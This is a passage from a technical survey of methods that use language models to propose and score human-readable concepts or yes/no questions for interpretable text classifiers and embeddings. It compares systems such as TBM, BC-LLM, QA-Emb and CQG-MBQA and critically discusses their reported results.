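Generated concepts can differ in kind. CB-LLM's include a judgment ("Excessive runtime"), a topic ("fan reactions and opinions") and a kind of information that an entry may contain ("The plant's method of reproduction"). Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, object to this mixture and use only adjectives. Their task is to recognize hate speech and counter speech (replies that push back against hate). They argue that adjectives suit this task because they describe a message's tone and intent,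 and that readers can easily check them.

A language model is asked whether the adjective describes a comment, and the comment's score is the probability that the answer begins with "yes". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.10, the score is 0.65. The same comment always gets the same score, which isn't guaranteed when the model's answer is randomly sampled.

The classifier had an average macro-F1 of 0.69 across five datasets in English and German. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms within each class, then averages over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The classifier beat the most recent published result on four of the datasets. Combining the adjective scores with a standard text network improved performance by 1.8% on average.

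However, social scientists chose the adjectives, starting from definitions in the research literature, and the language model only did the scoring. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues suggest that a model could propose the list too, but they didn't test that. Their results support using single adjectives as concepts, and a researcher could ask for them in a one-pass prompt. Adjectives would not suit every task, since no single adjective means "complains about the wait".

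### Filters and what they miss

Most pipelines filter the list before using it. A common set of filters comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023), a paper on images that also inspired C³M's prompt. These filters delete concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, and concepts with a similarity above 0.9 to one already kept.

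Length is a poor guide to quality. If applied to CB-LLM's film and Yelp lists, the 30-character limit would delete "Lack of tension-building scenes", one of the human-written examples, because it has 31 characters. It would keep "Engaging podcasts" and "Stylish and unique costumes", the second of which combines two properties that a film could have separately.

The order of the list can change which concepts the duplicate filter keeps. Suppose concept B has a similarity of 0.92 to A and 0.91 to C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.85. If A comes first, the filter keeps A and C and deletes B. If B comes first, it deletes A and C. Lowering the threshold removes more rewordings, but it can also remove opposites, since embeddings often place "great service" and "terrible service" close together.

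Exact matching, which K and colleagues used, has the reverse problem: it keeps questions that overlap in meaning. They checked their 50 questions by hand and reported no duplicates in meaning, but one of their lists asks about significant past medical conditions and, 17 places later, about the patient's history of chronic conditions. It also has separate questions about mental status and neurological status, which overlap heavily.

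These filters compare names, so they cannot detect concepts with different names that apply to the same texts. Detecting this overlap requires the scores, which later methods for selecting a small set, such as submodular selection, can use.

### Generic lists and missing evidence

CB-LLM's published explanations show that a list describing a type of text in general can fit the actual texts poorly. One Yelp customer complained that a $25 haircut had gone up to $32. The five concepts that contributed most to the negative prediction were "Inefficient payment systems", "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". "Overpriced" was not among them, although it was one of the human examples in the prompt. For an AG News story about mobile phone coverage in China, the top concept was "telecommunications and 5G technology". AG News has stories from 2004, years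 before 5G existed, so the concept reflects ChatGPT's associations with technology news rather than the content of the dataset.

This is partly due to the wording of the prompt. The Yelp prompts listed twelve types of business, including media, medical and parking, and asked for 100 concepts. A review of a place that serves sushi then received "Engaging podcasts" as one of its top five explanations. An earlier version of the system, described in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), explained the same review much better, with "Welcoming and friendly staff", "Amazing flavors" and "Delicious food", although "Great warranty and support" was also in its top five. The two versions had equally long lists and almost identical accuracy, so training also affects which concepts appear. Still, a shorter list of only restaurant concepts would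 have excluded podcasts and warranties.

Sun, Oikarinen and Weng also asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a concept matched five texts. In their larger study, the average rating was 3.92 for the texts on which the concept was most active and 3.08 for randomly chosen texts. The near-midpoint rating for random texts suggests that the workers were lenient or that many concepts are broad enough to fit almost any text.

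These studies do not show how much the list would change if the prompt were worded differently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's concept labels may be sensitive to the prompt, and its concept suggestions probably are too. Sun and colleagues report one prompt wording per class and no comparison with alternatives. The same prompt can also produce a different list on a second run.

A researcher can find many listed concepts that are absent from the texts by scoring a sample and dropping the concepts that almost never apply, as Tan and colleagues did. It is harder to notice when a concept is missing from the list, as originality was from the CEBaB aspects. The texts that the classifier gets wrong are a good place to look for such omissions.

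## Refining the list from the classifier's mistakes

Researchers can build the vocabulary from the texts a classifier gets wrong, starting with an empty list and adding one concept at a time. They argue that a concept belongs on the list if it separates texts that the current list confuses. A list written in one pass can meet that standard only by luck, because the language model writes it before the classifier has made any mistakes.

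The three-star and five-star reviews from Ludan and colleagues get the same concept scores until the list includes "menu variety". Until then, the prediction layer has to give both reviews the same rating, whatever its weights, so the best it can do is four stars, which is off by one star each time. Adding parking doesn't help, because neither review mentions it. A language model that knows only that the texts are restaurant reviews may not think of menu variety. It is more likely to if it sees these two reviews with their ratings, because they differ in few other ways.

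There is some independent evidence that a classifier's mistakes help in finding useful features. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) have one language model propose features of a text and another extract them. They then describe the classifier's errors to the first model in words, for example by pointing out pairs of texts that the classifier ranked in the wrong order. On three public datasets, the search with this feedback found features that predict well up to three times faster than an unguided search. This figure does not measure how well the final list explains anything.

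### How Text Bottleneck Models build a list

Ludan and colleagues call their system a Text Bottleneck Model (TBM). GPT-4 both proposes the concepts and scores the texts on them. Each concept is a record with six parts, and the prompt includes this example for product reviews:

| Part | Content for "build quality" |
|---|---|
| Name | Build quality |
| Description | How well made and durable the product is |
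| Question | What does the review say about build quality? |
| Possible responses | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Response guide | Criteria for each response; "flimsy", for instance, counts as negative |
| Response mapping | Positive is +1, negative is −1, the other two are 0 |

The record resembles a codebook entry, except that no pair of human coders has tried it out. Its mapping from answers to scores deserves more attention than it gets, because GPT-4 sets the ratios between scores when it writes the record, and training can't change them. Another example in the prompt, for scam emails, scores an extremely generous offer +1, no offer −1 and an ordinary offer −2. The prediction layer has one weight per concept, so an ordinary offer will always count twice as much against the scam label as no offer.

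The system then runs 30 rounds, each with five steps:

1. It looks for hard texts. For each training text, it finds the 10 texts with the most similar concept scores and averages the classifier's error over them. It selects the 20 texts whose neighborhoods have the highest error. In the first round there are no scores yet, so it selects texts at random.
2. It asks GPT-4 for a new concept. The prompt describes the dataset and its labels, shows the hard texts with their labels, and lists the concepts found so far to discourage duplicates.
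3. It sends the new record through a refining prompt, which shows GPT-4 several faulty records, such as one with an ambiguous question, and how to fix them.
4. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new concept, and the system trains a new prediction layer that includes it.
5. The system compares the new classifier with the old one on 100 randomly chosen training texts. It admits the concept only if the score improves by more than a set threshold.

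It makes sense to look at neighborhoods in step 1 because a single misclassified review may just have an odd rating, while a group of reviews with similar scores but different ratings suggests a missing concept.

Step 5 is less strict than it sounds, because the new prediction layer has already trained on the 100 texts used to decide whether to add the concept. Adding even an irrelevant concept nearly always helps a linear model fit its training texts slightly better, so keeping bad concepts out depends mostly on the threshold.

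To label a new review, GPT-4 answers each concept's question and quotes the passages that support its answer, so a reader can check the answers. The question for "menu variety" asks about both the variety and the originality of the menu. The four CEBaB aspects don't cover originality, which was the concern of the guest who had hoped for northern Italian dishes. But the combined question has no clear answer for a long menu of dishes that every chain serves, because such a menu is varied but unoriginal.

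### How accurate the classifiers were in 2023

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. To limit the cost, they used only 250 texts for training and 250 for testing on most datasets. The results are now dated, since both the scoring model and its competitors are several generations old.

| Classifier | Accuracy, three sentiment tasks | Squared error, three rating tasks (lower is better) | Accuracy, six other tasks |
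|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.745 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.593 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4, up to ten examples in the prompt | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| DeBERTa (a smaller network), fine-tuned | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.718 |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 0.643 | 1.781 | 0.494 |

The difference between 0.896 and 0.900 is three texts out of 750, so the bottleneck caused no measurable loss of accuracy on those sentiment tasks. TBM's lead over GPT-4 in the first column comes almost entirely from one dataset, the sentiment of lines of poetry (0.800 against 0.628). On film and product reviews, the two were within a percentage point. DeBERTa might have done better with more than 250 training texts.

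Results outside sentiment vary a lot. TBM and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 both scored 0.864 on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On fake news, TBM scored 0.755 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.950. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment, unlike news, divides into aspects that a reader can judge separately. Whether a claim is true may depend on when the article made it, and a weighted sum can't represent how one concept changes the meaning of another.

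### What was on the lists

Three people rated every concept on six of the datasets, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They found 25% of the concepts redundant, and 15% had leakage, meaning that the concept gives away the label. They also judged 9% too difficult to score, 6% too subjective and 1% irrelevant to the task.

All three raters were authors of the paper. They knew what the system was supposed to do and had an interest in its success, so the true rates of flawed concepts may be higher. The redundancy figure is still striking because every prompt included the list of existing concepts. Evidently, giving a model that list doesn't stop it from repeating the concepts in other words.

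Ludan and colleagues then had "crowd workers", students in a graduate AI class who earned extra credit, score texts on the concepts. On the CEBaB restaurant reviews, the median correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' was 0.814, and the median rate of identical answers was 89.3%. On fake news, the figures were 0.317 and 54.9%.

Part of the reason was concepts like "fact checking". GPT-4 generated the claim that it could fact-check an article without any outside source. The article alone isn't enough to verify its facts, so the concept's score measures something else, perhaps how plausible the article sounds. The concept still got onto the list because the only requirement was that it improve prediction. TBM's 0.755 on fake news is well above guessing, but a reader who took the concept names at face value would misunderstand how TBM achieved it.

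TBM does let a researcher watch the list grow. Ludan and colleagues plot a *learning curve* that shows the error on test texts after each round, along with the concept that the system added. For Yelp reviews, the error fell sharply when "customer recommendation" arrived and barely moved for "mention of overpricing". This doesn't mean that price is unimportant to Yelp customers. People who find a place overpriced tend not to recommend it, so the earlier concept may already have absorbed most of what the later one could add. ("Customer recommendation" also comes close to restating the star rating, a problem that a later section takes up.)

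The curves can also reveal faults in a dataset. On SNLI, TBM relied on concepts such as "hypothesis truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. Earlier researchers had shown that classifiers can exploit quirks in how annotators wrote the SNLI sentences, without comparing the two sentences in each pair. This problem is fairly obvious from the concept list but can't be seen from the accuracy of 0.864.

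### Few texts and a fixed order

A concept list refined from the classifier's mistakes can overfit to a few of them. Ludan and colleagues trained TBM three times on 50 restaurant reviews. Each time, performance improved until the list had about five concepts and then got worse. One run added "menu misrepresentation", presumably because one or two hard reviews complained about it. None of five runs with 250 reviews produced that concept. Ludan and colleagues add that 50 texts may be too few to set reliable weights, even for good concepts.

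The order in which concepts are added matters too, because each addition changes which texts count as hard in the next round. Five runs with identical starting conditions on CEBaB mostly found the same main concepts, including food quality, service quality and menu variety, but their squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. This spread is much wider than the gap between TBM and DeBERTa on the same dataset (0.367 against 0.346 in the main results), so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better.

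The two best runs, with errors of 0.29 and 0.36, both produced lists containing concepts that leak the label, such as "dining experience" and "overall restaurant quality". A researcher who ran the system five times and kept the most accurate list would have chosen one of the least informative lists. TBM also never removes a concept, so an early mistake stays on the list and influences everything after it.

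### Swapping concepts instead of adding them

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this kind of method because the language model is given too few texts to propose good concepts and can't revise its earlier proposals. Newer models accept much longer prompts, which weakens the first criticism but not the second. The paper's system, BC-LLM, keeps the list at a fixed length, usually four to ten concepts, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them.

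Suppose the list is food, service and noise, and the system is reconsidering noise. Before the search began, a language model wrote short keyphrases for every review, such as "cold soup" or "long wait". The system drops noise and, on a random half of the reviews, fits a model that predicts the rating from food, service and all the keyphrases. The keyphrases with the largest weights show what food and service fail to explain. If "long wait" and "slow kitchen" are near the top, the language model might propose "Does the reviewer complain about the wait?" It proposes about ten candidates at once and scores the reviews on all of them.

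The other half of the reviews then decides. In the simplest version, the system accepts a candidate with this probability:

α = min(1, P(held-out labels | new list) / P(held-out labels | old list))

Each P is the probability that the classifier gives to the actual labels of the held-out reviews, averaged over plausible weights after training on the first half. Suppose there are 50 held-out reviews and the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 0.70 with the old list. If the probability rises to 0.71 with the new list, the labels are about twice as likely, (0.71/0.70)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.03, and the system accepts the swap. If it falls to 0.69, the ratio is about 0.49, and the system accepts the swap roughly half the time. With 500 held-out reviews, the same small loss would give a ratio below 0.001, and the system would almost always keep the old list. In practice, Feng and colleagues use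 a version that first draws one of the ten candidates, favoring the better ones, and then applies a similar test.

Accepting a slightly worse list keeps the search from getting stuck on whichever concepts came first. This procedure is a form of Metropolis sampling, a standard technique in Bayesian statistics. If its assumptions hold, it visits each list roughly in proportion to the list's probability given the data and the language model's prior.

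Splitting the data lets the system reject the language model's bad proposals. Feng and colleagues consider two simpler designs and reject both. If the model proposes concepts without seeing any data, most will be irrelevant, and scoring them wastes money. If it sees all the data and the system treats its proposals as correct Bayesian inference, the acceptance probability is always 1, so the system can't reject a bad concept. TBM's admission test is uncomfortably close to the second design, since it scores a concept on texts that the classifier has trained on.

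### What uncertainty over concept lists means

BC-LLM returns a collection of lists, and the share of lists that contain a concept indicates how strongly the data support it. Feng and colleagues used it to predict from discharge notes which heart failure patients would return to hospital. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists, "complex medical history" in 59%, hypertension in 47% and "multiple medications prescribed" in 12%. A single list of these four concepts would not have shown the differences in support.

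A concept can have a low percentage because other lists contain another wording of the same idea. "Substance dependence" appeared in only 6% of the lists, but it means nearly the same as "history of drug use". The classifier's prediction is also an average over all the lists, so a doctor can no longer check it with one short sum like the one for the restaurant review.

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real patient notes and invented an outcome that depended on whether the patient drank, smoked, used drugs, was unemployed or was retired. The language model was not told what the outcome was. With 400 notes for training, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a classifier that used the five true concepts, and it recovered those concepts better than the competing methods did. The test was favorable in one respect, because the invented outcome came from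 a weighted sum of yes/no answers, which is exactly the kind of rule the classifier can represent.

The hospital task was harder. The hospital's existing model, which used laboratory values and similar data, had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts that BC-LLM drew from the notes raised this to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for both a one-pass list and a version that kept adding concepts in response to errors. With only 500 test patients, the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.58 to 0.70 for BC-LLM, 0.52 to 0.66 for the adding version). Four clinicians, who didn't know which method had produced which concept, rated BC-LLM's concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, while no other method exceeded 2.1. These blind ratings are more persuasive than ratings by a system's own authors, although they covered few concepts.

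Feng and colleagues also compared iteration with a one-pass list. On bird photographs, they gave GPT-4o-mini the keyphrases that best predicted the species and asked for concepts once. This one-pass classifier was 64.0% accurate, while the version that kept adding concepts in response to errors reached only 53.8%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the order reversed, with 58.3% for one pass and 64.0% for adding. Swapping was the most accurate with both models, at 68.0% and 66.5%. Their adding method ran for 10 rounds instead of TBM's 30, so it isn't a test of TBM itself. Still, the results suggest that adding concepts from errors isn't reliably better than asking once, and that being able to remove concepts matters.

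They also prove that, as the data grow, the search settles on the best possible list even if the language model's proposals are often poor. The proof assumes that the model always has some minimum chance of proposing a concept that belongs on that list, because testing cannot add a concept such as originality if the model never proposes it.

### The cost, and a version for ten examples

K and colleagues object to the cost of iteration. Building a TBM takes up to 7,500 answers from a language model (30 × 250), but applying the finished list can take many more. Labeling ten thousand new reviews with 30 concepts needs 300,000 answers, although one call can cover several of them. BC-LLM's lists are shorter, but the hospital version still needed around 20,000 calls to build (1,000 patients, four concepts and five passes), and a new patient's note needs a score for every concept that appears in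 any of the lists.

Feng and colleagues reply that the usual alternative is worse, since scoring a thousand notes on 500 concepts chosen in advance would take 500,000 answers. That is true if a language model does the scoring, but Sun and colleagues compared embeddings instead. Ludan and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scores.

*Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) combines refinement with scoring that takes little compute. The system needs as few as ten training examples and predicts from the similarity between a text and the concepts. The details and figures that follow come from a summary on Papernotes, a website that digests research papers. A language model writes and revises the concepts, but only an embedding model processes new texts.

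The method has no trained prediction layer, because ten examples are too few to learn weights from. Each concept belongs to a class in advance. *Prototype concepts* describe what the texts of one class have in common, and *discriminative concepts* describe what one class has and a particular rival class lacks. The prompt for discriminative concepts includes examples of both classes, much as TBM's prompt includes reviews that the classifier has confused.

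Prediction takes two steps. The system averages a text's similarity to the closest prototype concepts of each class and shortlists the classes with the highest averages. It then compares each pair on the shortlist using the discriminative concepts, and combines the two results:

score = α × prototype score + (1 − α) × discriminative score

In a made-up example, a news story about a chipmaker's profits has prototype scores of 0.50 for business and 0.52 for technology, so technology is slightly ahead. The story's similarity is 0.60 to "reports earnings or share prices", which separates business from technology, and 0.40 to "explains how a device works", which separates technology from business. Business therefore gets a discriminative score of +0.20 and technology gets −0.20. With α = 0.75, the totals are 0.425 for business and 0.34 for technology. The explanation covers both why the story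 is business news and why it isn't technology news, which a list of weighted concepts doesn't do directly.

The repair depends on the kind of mistake. If the correct class missed the shortlist, the language model rewrites that class's prototype concepts. If the correct class made the shortlist but lost, the model rewrites the discriminative concepts that led to the wrong choice. If no rewriting corrects the mistake, the model writes new concepts. Each rewritten concept must stay at least as similar as before to the texts it already matched correctly.

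The table shows accuracy in percent as Zheng and colleagues added these parts one by one. MedAbs is a medical dataset, and FinaQuery is a financial one.

| Version | SST2 | AG News | MedAbs | FinaQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype concepts only | 75.1 | 72.2 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| With discriminative concepts | 80.3 | 79.3 | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| With refinement, no constraint | 76.8 | 81.4 | 59.0 | 69.0 |
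| With refinement and constraint | 81.3 | 82.4 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| With a fine-tuned embedding model | 83.9 | 85.5 | 60.7 | 77.4 |
| Best other concept bottleneck model | 63.3 | 68.3 | 37.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek, with examples in the prompt | 96.3 | 79.0 | 63.7 | 83.6 |

On SST2, refinement without the constraint lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, the same overfitting that TBM showed with 50 reviews. With the constraint, refinement helped on all four datasets, but only by 1.0 point on SST2, compared with 6.9 on FinaQuery. The benefit evidently depends on the task, so a researcher can't assume that refinement is worth the effort.

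The large lead over other concept bottleneck models holds only for tiny training sets. CB-LLM, the strongest rival on AG News, scored 68.3%, but the same method reached 94.5% in Sun and colleagues' own tests with far more training data. The gap to DeepSeek on SST2 is also large, which Papernotes attributes to how little content SST2's sentences carry. Embeddings also tend to place opposites close together, which probably hurts when the task is to tell praise from complaint.

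Refinement can also change only the definitions and keep the same list. *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) does this for webpage classification. In each round, a language model revises the definitions, given the current ones and their macro-F1 score. Depending on the version, it may also be given pages from categories that the classifier often confuses, or a history of earlier definitions and their scores. Revising the definition would suit a concept like "menu variety", which belongs on the list but covers two things at once.

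### Gaps that mistakes don't reveal

A loop that learns from errors looks only for concepts that would reduce them. It would therefore miss the result that noise has no effect on ratings, as would any procedure that picks concepts for their predictive power. Errors are also a poor guide to new concepts when they come from wrong scores instead of missing concepts. If the classifier misjudges a review because GPT-4 misread its sarcasm, adding a concept would not correct the misreading.

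Leaking concepts cause more trouble, because they remove the errors that the loop learns from. Once "overall restaurant quality" is on the list, the classifier can tell apart the two reviews that differ only in menu variety and rates both correctly. The next prompt then omits them, and "menu variety" may never come up. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) measures the list against an unrestricted model instead of the labels, which gives a different way to look for gaps. A later section covers this method.

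Ludan and colleagues point out that anyone can add, delete or edit the plain-language concepts while the system is still building the list. If a researcher deletes "overall restaurant quality" and resumes the search, accuracy will fall, and the reviews that the classifier now confuses will go back into the prompt.

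## Writing concepts as yes/no questions

Ludan and colleagues gave every concept a question with several possible responses. Other researchers define each concept as a single yes/no question. They argue that a question makes clear what to decide about a text, so a person and a language model can work from the same instruction. The answer converts directly to a score, 1 for yes and 0 for no, without a separately designed mapping like TBM's.

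For the concept "noise" in the worked example, suppose one review complains about a deafening room, another praises a quiet jazz trio, and a third praises the place for being loud and lively. All three relate to noise, and an embedding model would probably score them all as similar to the word. The answer to "Does the reviewer complain about the noise?" is yes only for the first review, while the answer to "Does the review describe a loud room?" is yes for the first and third. Either question could be right, but the researcher has to choose, and readers can see which one she chose. A review that never mentions noise scores 0 on both questions.

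Binary scores also make the prediction layer easier to read. A question's weight is how much the sum changes when the answer goes from no to yes, so all the weights are on the same scale. People can answer the same questions, so a researcher can calculate kappa between the model and a human coder, as with two human coders. But a question alone lacks the rules for borderline cases that a codebook entry has.

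### QA-Emb: predicting brain activity from answers

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, built embeddings entirely from such answers. Their method, QA-Emb, puts d questions about a text x to a language model and lists the answers:

v(x) = [a₁(x), a₂(x), …, a_d(x)], where each a is 1 for yes and 0 for no

The questions "Is time mentioned in the input?", "Is the sentence a command?" and "Does the sentence include numerical information?" turn the text "Be there by noon" into [1, 1, 0]. The language model's weights stay fixed, so building the embedding means choosing the questions.

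Benara and colleagues used the answers to predict brain activity instead of a label. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which recorded activity in about 100,000 voxels (small regions) of each brain. For each point in a story, QA-Emb answers the questions about the previous ten words, and a linear layer predicts the activity from the answers. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on two stories not used in training.

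The best list of questions would have the lowest prediction error, but nobody can search through every possible question. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from six prompts. They used some to request questions about first-person stories or about meaning in general, and one to request questions that neuroscience suggests matter for brain activity. Another included sentences from the stories. The first three prompts produced 376 questions, with an average correlation of 0.111. Adding the other three brought the total to 674 questions but raised the correlation only to 0.116.

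The correlation of 0.116 is 26% higher than that of Eng1000, an interpretable baseline from neuroscience whose 985 features each measure how often words occur near a particular other word. It is 5% higher than that of BERT, an older language model, and 7% lower than that of the best model from Meta's LLaMA family. These correlations are all low, partly because they are averaged over the whole brain, including regions that hardly respond to stories.

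To shorten the list, Benara and colleagues used elastic net, a regression that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. For one listener, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all the Eng1000 features. The full 674 questions reached at least 0.136 for the same person, so the short list had a correlation about a tenth lower, but it fits on one page. Its weights partly match earlier findings in neuroscience. For example, the question about descriptions of a physical setting had high weights in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to places.

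The 29 questions still overlap. Three concern dialogue, and two others are "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?" These two rank last by average absolute weight, at 0.547 and 0.545 of the top question's value. If their answers nearly always match and their weights have the same sign, a single question about places would score about 1.09 on the same scale and rank first instead of last.

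A language model can also do the pruning. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four datasets, then showed it all 100 and asked which were relevant to each dataset. It kept about 26 on average. The separation between classes, measured as the average distance between texts of different classes minus the average distance within a class, rose from 0.095 to 0.191. But GPT-4 kept about as many questions as it had written for each dataset, so it may have done little more than pick out the ones meant for that dataset.

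A follow-up by Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, uses 35 questions that stand for theories about which parts of language the brain responds to. According to the project's web page, Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, these questions outperform even black-box models, both on fMRI and on recordings from electrodes placed on the brain (ECoG). A reviewer of the paper in *Open reviews* (2026) disputes this, writing that LLaMA clearly did better for one of the three listeners and that the questions alone were among the weakest models on the ECoG data. The comparison also limited the language models to ten words of context.

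The reviewer's deeper objection is that predicting brain activity from a question doesn't show that the brain uses that question. For example, visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and about reflection, although the listeners only heard the stories. A different set of features could also predict equally well with quite different weights, so the 35 questions are one convenient description among many. The reviewer still liked the work and accepted that the questions are easier to interpret than an embedding.

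### CQG-MBQA: questions that separate neighboring texts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CB-LLM, argue in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that QA-Emb's prompts produce generic questions, many of which get a yes for almost any text. Their system, CQG-MBQA, writes questions that separate a group of texts from similar ones. In their example about whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes, but a question about echolocation fits only the whales and dolphins.

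The system first turns 6.8 million texts into vectors and groups them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, it shows GPT-4o-mini 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from the rest. It prompts the model to write ten questions whose answer should be yes for all 6 texts from the cluster and no for the other 36.

A filter then tests each question on ten more texts, five from the cluster and five from outside it:

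quality = (share of yes inside the cluster) − (share of yes outside it)

Zhong and colleagues ranked their descriptions by the same kind of difference. CQG-MBQA keeps at most the four best questions per cluster and deletes any question whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of a question already kept. This leaves 9,614 questions.

Sun, Huang and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, would cost $244,551. Instead, they had GPT-4o-mini answer each question for only 1,000 texts and trained a small model, made up of a fixed embedding model and a tiny classifier for each question, to imitate the answers. Embedding the whole collection with this model costs about $41, including the training data.

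The table shows averages over seven datasets for each task, out of 100. Similarity measures how well the embeddings' ranking of sentence pairs by closeness in meaning matches human ratings. Retrieval measures how high the right documents rank in the first ten search results, and clustering measures how well automatic groups match known topics. The QA-Emb row uses questions from an adapted version of one QA-Emb prompt, answered by the same kind of small model.

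| Embedding | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces present in the text | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| QA-Emb questions | 65.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| CQG-MBQA questions | 77.6 | 30.3 | 35.5 |
| BM25 (search by matching words) | – | 48.0 | – |
| AnglE (ordinary embedding) | 85.9 | 60.0 | 42.1 |

The contrastive questions are much better than the generic ones on all three tasks. AnglE is the most informative comparison, because CQG-MBQA's small model computes its answers from AnglE's vectors. Turning those vectors into yes/no answers lowered the similarity score by 8.3 points and halved the retrieval score. Word matching also beats the questions at retrieval, which often depends on exact names and terms.

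The small model agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of answers, but always answering no would have matched it on 88%, since GPT-4o-mini answered yes only 12% of the time. When the small model answered yes, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time. Explanations consist of the yes answers, so about one in four of the reasons a reader sees would be wrong by GPT-4o-mini's judgment.

*QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to medicine. When the system writes questions for a cluster, the prompt also includes the concepts from a standard medical vocabulary that occur in the cluster's texts. With a trained classifier for each of its 8,855 questions, QIME scored 43.6 on medical clustering and 32.2 on medical retrieval, compared with 41.1 and 26.4 for CQG-MBQA.

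A version of QIME without classifiers did better still, at 44.9 and 41.1. It picks 256 questions whose embeddings are similar to the text's but not to each other's, and marks each one 1 without answering it. The question "Does the patient have no chest pain?" could therefore get a 1 for a note that describes severe chest pain, since both are about chest pain. Because this version scored highest without answering any questions, a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the answers are right.

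### A hierarchy of questions

To explain why CQG-MBQA rates two texts as similar, a reader has to look at every question that gets a yes for both. Sun, Huang and colleagues call the number of these questions the *cognitive load*. It averaged 449 in their similarity tests, fewer than the 1,467 for QA-Emb but still far too many to read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to solve this by arranging questions from general to specific. They also wanted to find out how specific questions should be, which a flat list can't show.

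They split the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five, which gives four levels with nearly 5,000 clusters at the lowest. They write and filter questions at every level using roughly the same method as CQG-MBQA. Clusters at higher levels cover more varied texts, so their questions are more general.

The next step links each question to a parent one level up. A language model turns the questions into statements, and a second model estimates how likely one statement is to follow from another. Each question's parent is the one in the enclosing cluster that follows most clearly from it. To explain why two texts are similar, the system shows the parents of their shared questions. Several questions often have the same parent. The embedding still uses the specific questions, so its accuracy doesn't change.

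The table gives average scores at each level on the same tasks as before, minus one retrieval dataset. The flat list is the researchers' own rerun of CQG-MBQA.

| Questions | Number | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| Level 4 (most specific) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Flat list | 16,419 | 79.3 | 30.9 | 38.2 |

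Organizing the questions into levels gave readers fewer questions to look at for about the same embedding accuracy, especially at the deepest level. Oda and colleagues recommend level 3 as the best balance, which seems right for similarity and clustering. But for retrieval, moving from level 4 to level 3 lowers the score by 4.3 points, or about 14%.

Replacing a question with its parent is safe only if a yes to the question implies a yes to the parent. Oda and colleagues report that for many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions pass this test, so up to a third may not. In one example, a question about "health or medical conditions" has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An article about grief would get a yes for the first and a no for the second, and the reader would see only the no. Oda and colleagues' measure of cognitive load is also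 just a count, and they acknowledge that they still need a fuller evaluation with people.

### Rules for a well-formed question

Published lists contain many questions that are hard to interpret. The table shows some of them, with a suggested repair for each.

| Question | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the sentence involve planning or decision-making?" | A yes doesn't show which of the two applies | Ask two questions |
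| "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" | Almost every text gets a yes | Ask whether the article promotes an extreme diet |
| "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" | The text doesn't contain the answer | Ask whether the article explains a term to students |
| "Is the method discussed in the article aligned with scientific standards?" | Answerers may have different standards in mind | Ask whether the study had a control group |

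Contrastive prompts tend to produce compound questions. In early trials, Sun, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often satisfied the prompt by joining two conditions instead of finding a deeper property that the texts shared. For the whales, it could have asked whether an animal lives in water and is a mammal. A no doesn't show which condition failed. The team told the model to avoid "and" and "or" unless necessary, but "or" still appears in the final list. It does little harm when it joins near-synonyms, as in "personal health or well-being".

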